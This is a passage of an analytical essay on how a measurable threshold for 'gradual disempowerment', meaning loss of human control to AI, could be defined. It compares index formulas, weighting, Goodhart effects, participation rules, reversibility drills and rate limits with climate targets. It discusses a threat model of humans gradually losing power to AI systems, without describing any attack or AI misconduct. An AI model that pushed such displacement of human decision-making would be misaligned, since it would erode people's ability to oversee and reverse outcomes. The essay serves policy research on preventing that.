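Suppose researchers could score people's control over the economy, culture and politics from 0 to 1, and everyone accepted the scores.

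| Country | Economy | Culture | Politics | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The mean ranks Q above P, while the minimum puts P far above Q. If a treaty obliged every country below 0.6 to restrict AI, neither would have to act under the mean, and only Q would under the minimum. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, ranks P higher but leaves Q just above the threshold. Q's government could therefore accept every score and still deny that it had to act.

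The weights matter too. If the economy makes up a share w of the index, and culture and politics split the rest equally, Q's mean is 0.9 − 0.6w. Q falls below P when w exceeds about 42 per cent, and below the threshold when w exceeds 50 per cent.

The United Nations faced this choice with the Human Development Index. In 2010 it replaced the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, so that high income would compensate less for poor schooling.

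Evidence could help choose a formula for human control. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss in one system to spread to the others, which would make Q's 0.3 an early sign of trouble and the minimum a better warning than the mean. The mean would be more suitable if Q's voters could use their political strength to make up for their economic weakness, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would work for long, because the state has economic leverage over people who live on its payments. Records from many countries could show whether low economic scores tend to come before falls in the other two scores.

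Even with those records, people would have to decide how much a strong score should be allowed to offset a weak one. Climate negotiators face a similar question about regions. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) ask whether one can take a global average if the risk is high in some regions and low in others, which would mean accepting that half the world lives in danger.

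### Measures that become targets

A threshold also gives people a reason to manipulate the measure. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor (Campbell's law). The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control (Goodhart's law).

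Suppose a survey finds that officials who reject at least 5 per cent of an AI's recommendations on grant applications also catch most of its serious mistakes. The government then makes 5 per cent compulsory, and officials who are short of rejections turn down a few applications at random. The rejection rate no longer indicates how carefully they check, as Goodhart's law predicts. Some applicants also lose grants they should have received, which is the damage to the process itself that Campbell described.

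A government cannot lower the measured global temperature by changing its own records, but it can make its emissions look smaller by changing how it counts them. Most indicators of human control are more like emissions accounts, because the offices and companies being assessed would keep the records. An outside inspector who arrived unannounced and planted new errors every year would be harder to deceive.

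An index can also change society when nobody cheats. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how a belief can make itself true. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Economists have found that indices and models can have similar effects on markets. If a country published a low score for citizens' political control, some citizens might decide that voting was pointless, which would reduce their influence further, while others might organise to win it back.

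### How the climate limits came about

The best reply to the sceptic is that governments committed to preventing dangerous climate change long before they agreed on what was dangerous. In the 1992 United Nations climate convention, they pledged to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Knutti and colleagues point out that the convention gives neither the level nor a way to judge what is dangerous.

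Three years later, the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Government delegates argued at length over the wording at a meeting in Madrid, and the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, proposed "discernible". The IPCC also warned in the same summary that the human signal was still emerging from natural variability. Governments had therefore promised to prevent the danger before scientists could say with any confidence that they had detected a human effect.

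Temperature limits came later. According to National Geographic, international scientific panels suggested a limit of 2 °C in the early 1990s, partly to keep the climate close to the stable conditions of the previous 12,000 years. Governments took up the figure in Copenhagen in 2009 and formally adopted it in 2012. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added the aim of 1.5 °C.

Knutti and colleagues argue that no scientific assessment ever identified 2 °C as a safe limit, although many people believe that scientists did. They describe the number as a political compromise between what governments considered achievable and what they considered tolerable, and compare it to choosing a single speed limit for all roads. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, give science a larger role and say that the agreement reflects the latest understanding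 of systemic risks.

Both positions can be largely right. Scientists can estimate how the risks grow with warming. According to Knutti and colleagues, very hot days become about six times as common at 1 °C of warming and more than twenty times as common at 2 °C. Whether avoiding that increase is worth the cost depends on what people value. Nobody has equivalent figures for human control. A government choosing between minimum scores of 0.5 and 0.6 would not know how much more harm to expect at the lower level.

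The 1992 convention is also a weaker precedent than it appears, because although it set no value, it named a variable, the concentration of greenhouse gases, which scientists had measured continuously since the 1950s. A treaty against "dangerous loss of human control" would have neither a variable nor a value. However, negotiators later moved from concentrations to temperature, so the first variable need not be the final one. Knutti and colleagues explain that temperature has an advantage because it would continue to change for decades even if concentrations stayed constant, and because harm follows it more closely.

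A target quantity should relate clearly to the aim, be accurately observable in the present and the past, respond to human actions in ways scientists understand, and be easy to explain. Global temperature largely meets these requirements. The share of planted errors that officials catch would be easy to explain and to observe today, but hardly any office has past records of it, and its relation to control over a whole society is unknown.

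The early promise did not lead to early success. Knutti and colleagues judged in 2016 that the 2 °C target had not brought about the necessary cuts. Greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, according to Investor.bg's *Прагът на глобално затопяне от 1,5 градуса по Целзий*. Governments can evidently start addressing a danger before they have defined it, but they might have much less time to refine the definition for a loss of human control than they have had for climate change.

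### When has a limit been crossed?

The Paris Agreement specifies a variable, global temperature, and a value, 1.5 °C of warming, but not how to tell when the world has passed that value. Richard Betts and other Met Office scientists pointed this out in *Nature* in 2023, according to the University of Exeter. A single year above 1.5 °C does not count, because the agreement concerns long-term warming. But if "long-term" means a twenty-year average, scientists must wait ten years after the crossing to confirm it. At the rate of 0.27 °C per decade that Forster and colleagues estimate, warming would by then have reached almost 1.8 °C.

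*Approaching 1.5°C*, by Betts and others, proposes averaging the last ten years of observations with a forecast for the next ten. This gave a warming level of 1.26 °C in 2023, with a range of 1.13 to 1.43 °C. Official figures can lag behind such estimates. At that year's climate summit in Dubai, governments noted warming of about 1.1 °C, which the paper describes as already out of date because it was the average for 2011 to 2020.

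The delay is already happening. The European climate service Copernicus put 2024 at 1.6 °C above pre-industrial levels and 2025 at 1.47 °C, according to Down To Earth's *2025 third warmest year on record, as 3-year period breaches 1.5°C threshhold* (2026). Forster and colleagues put both years about 0.1 °C lower. The average for 2023 to 2025 exceeded 1.5 °C in the Copernicus data, yet Telegraph India's *2025 ranks among three warmest years on record* (2026) gives the long-term level as about 1.4 °C. *Global warming less than 1.5°C is already a thing of the past* (ten Brinke, 2026) describes one study that projects the crossing by 2028 and another that projects it in 2029. The second study also finds that present warming is statistically indistinguishable from 1.5 °C.

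The baseline is also uncertain. Knutti and colleagues note that the IPCC had used 1750 as the pre-industrial date, although no instrumental record of global temperature existed before about 1850. No one can force a government to act, either. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and Mogensen reports in *U.N. admits exceeding 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is ‘unavoidable’* that the United Nations' environment programme expects the world to pass 1.5 °C within a few years.

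So the Paris limit lacks several of the things that the sceptic says a binding threshold needs. Even so, most of these estimates of the date lie within a few years of each other, because all the scientists are measuring the same quantity. In the example of countries P and Q, one analyst could say that Q had crossed the threshold years ago, while another said that it was nowhere near it. More data would bring the climate scientists closer together, but it would not reconcile analysts who had chosen different formulas.

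Even without an agreed metric, it could help to accept an early sign in place of final proof, as climate scientists can. *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds* finds that under current policies, once three individual years have exceeded 1.5 °C, human-caused warming has very likely reached that level. WAM's *Copernicus predicts 2026 to be second-warmest year on record* (2026) reports that 2026 is virtually certain to become the second year above 1.5 °C.

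Researchers can also test an indicator on past data. *Approaching 1.5°C*, by Betts, Belcher and colleagues, compares the years in which different indicators show the world passing 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 °C. Researchers who propose an index of human control could likewise apply it to countries where people are known to have lost political influence, and see how soon it would have detected the loss.

### Minimum human participation

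Some thresholds don't require an overall index. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the groups that can decide an outcome, at least in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary by area, depending on what makes a decision legitimate there and how easily people could reverse it.

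European law already contains rules of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers may exempt some police and border uses.

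An inspector can check such a rule without any theory of human control, by counting the people who confirmed the match. But those people may have no influence on the decision. Ten officials who must sign 2,000 automated decisions in a day satisfy the rule even if none of them reads anything. Requiring officials to spend a minimum time on each case, or to catch a minimum share of planted errors, would make the rule harder to satisfy in name only.

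Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the more value participation rules sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them, and that countries that accept this loss may fall behind those that do not. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Developers' thresholds mostly concern something other than human disempowerment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets levels for what a model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and links those levels to safeguards. Measuring the model avoids the difficulty of measuring society. But the same capability can strengthen people in one office and displace them in another, so the framework does not limit how much influence people may lose.

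### Tests of reversibility

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could return to human decision-making. A benefits office that decides 1,000 cases a week with AI might have to show once a year that its staff can decide the 400 most urgent ones without AI and with no more mistakes than usual. To pass, the office would need to keep trained people, accessible files and written procedures.

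A drill like this avoids much of the argument about baselines. Observers can check whether 400 claimants got a decision without knowing how much influence people had in 2015, or would have had without AI. The drill also gives direct evidence on whether people could recover what they had lost.

Knutti and colleagues distinguish changes that merely last a long time from those that are hard to undo even when their cause weakens. The Greenland ice sheet might regrow only in a climate colder than today's. Institutions could behave similarly. A ministry that closes its training college when software handles 70 per cent of its work cannot necessarily return to human decisions by reducing the software's share to 69 per cent, because it may have to rebuild the college first. Drills would therefore have to start while staff still have the skills.

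Passing these drills would not prove that a whole society could reverse course. One office can borrow experienced staff from its neighbours for a week, but that would not work if every office needed them at once. A drill also tests whether people could take over, but not whether those who profit from the system would let them.

### Limits on the rate of change

A government could instead limit how fast human participation falls, whatever its level. Knutti and colleagues discuss limits on the rate of warming, which would help because slower change gives people more time to adapt buildings and species more time to move. However, natural variability strongly affects the rate over short periods. They suggest limits on longer trends may have received too little attention.

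Suppose a rule forbids the human-led share of a ministry's decisions from falling by more than 3 percentage points in a year. If random fluctuations in each year's figure have a standard deviation of 2 points, a ministry with no real decline would break the limit about one year in seven. The same limit on the average yearly fall over ten years would make false alarms extremely unlikely, but the government would have to wait ten years for the result.

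A rate limit also permits any loss that is slow enough. If the ministry's human-led share fell by 2 points a year, its true trend would never break the rule, yet the share would drop from 95 to 35 per cent in thirty years. Since gradual disempowerment consists of small steps, a rate limit would need a minimum level alongside it. The rate limit could still give people time to notice the loss and test whether they could reverse it.

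### Several indicators with separate limits

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues instead proposed "planetary boundaries", separate limits for nine processes such as climate change, ozone loss and the loss of species. Their limit for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, well below the present concentration. Because each process has its own unit, nobody has to decide how many extinct species equal one part per million of carbon dioxide.

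For human control, a government might set separate minimums for the share of planted errors caught, the share of wrong decisions that citizens can get reversed, and the number of essential services that can run without AI. A critic of one minimum could still accept the others. *getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) makes a related argument against relying on a single temperature goal. It recommends goals that reflect the variety of things people are trying to manage, and indicators that firms and governments can deliver.

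Someone still has to choose the indicators and decide how many breaches should trigger action. If one breach is enough, a longer list produces more false alarms. With nine independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 37 per cent. If action requires several breaches, a severe loss in a single area may not trigger it, as happened with country Q when the mean was used. Knutti and colleagues warn that combining several climate targets opens a new debate about which to choose and how to weigh them. They also find little evidence that global warming has a single boundary between safe and dangerous, though some local systems have clear thresholds.

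### Would people resist before the threshold?

The case for thresholds assumes that a society might keep losing control unless something prompts it to act. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes that this decline would be smooth. His paper, published in August 2026, criticises the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh for their choice of feedbacks rather than for lacking a metric. He thinks they describe feedbacks that make the loss worse but leave out those that would slow it, especially organised resistance.

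English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance like this, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. He also expects different outcomes in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ, so he doubts there will be one global path to disempowerment.

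Fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden political change before such AI exists, which has been called a "social singularity". A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might lead people to prevent it. A published threshold could have the same effect, because campaigners would know what to demand and when.

The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and ways to strengthen democracy, but they spend much more time explaining why these might fail. However, Jedlička's examples do not settle the matter. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove this need. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance keeps working as dependence on people falls. Researchers could study this by recording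 which protests against AI succeed, and whether they succeed less often where machines can already do the protesters' jobs.

Jedlička also concedes that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, and that his mechanisms are not a predictive model. A long, quiet decline would be consistent with both views. A threshold would still be useful during such a decline, because nobody could rely on unrest arriving in time or improving matters.

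### Can the hypothesis be tested?

Without an agreed measure of human influence, the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment may seem to fit every possible observation, which would make it impossible to refute and unable to explain anything. If incomes rise, a proponent can say that the loss is relative. If people report that they are satisfied, the proponent can say that AI may have shaped their wants, and if they resist successfully, that the real loss may still be to come.

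The proponents' best answer is that their argument is made up of separate claims, some of which researchers can test without measuring human influence as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues set out six. One is that institutions serve people less well as they rely less on human work. If that is true, a benefits office that replaces most of its staff with AI should, other things being equal, become slower to correct its mistakes when citizens complain. Another is that losses in one system spread to others. In that case, policy should later respond less to residents in regions where wages fall relative to AI profits than in similar regions where wages hold up.

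Such tests can produce evidence against the hypothesis if its supporters state their predictions beforehand. They might predict that in offices where AI has replaced at least half the staff, the share of wrong decisions that citizens get reversed will fall by at least 10 percentage points in five years compared with similar offices. If that share stayed the same or rose in most of them, that would be evidence against the claim about dependence. The evidence from oil states is an early test of the same claim for whole governments, and political scientists disagree about the result.

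Anyone making a prediction of this kind also needs to state its conditions. Suppose parliament reads the forecast, passes a law that protects appeals, and the reversal rate holds steady. Supporters of the forecast could say that the warning worked, while critics could say that there was never any danger. Data from offices that the law doesn't cover would help to show who was right. Climate scientists state their conditions by predicting how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions, instead of predicting what governments will do.

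Other parts of the hypothesis are harder to test. Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent until a very long time has passed, and by then the answer would be of little use. Kulveit and colleagues also write that disempowerment may cause harms that people cannot easily conceptualise or recognise in advance. That may be true, but no observation could count against a claim about harms that nobody can describe, so the claim cannot support a threshold. To act on the hypothesis, a government would have to rely on the testable parts, such as whether citizens can still get a wrong decision reversed.
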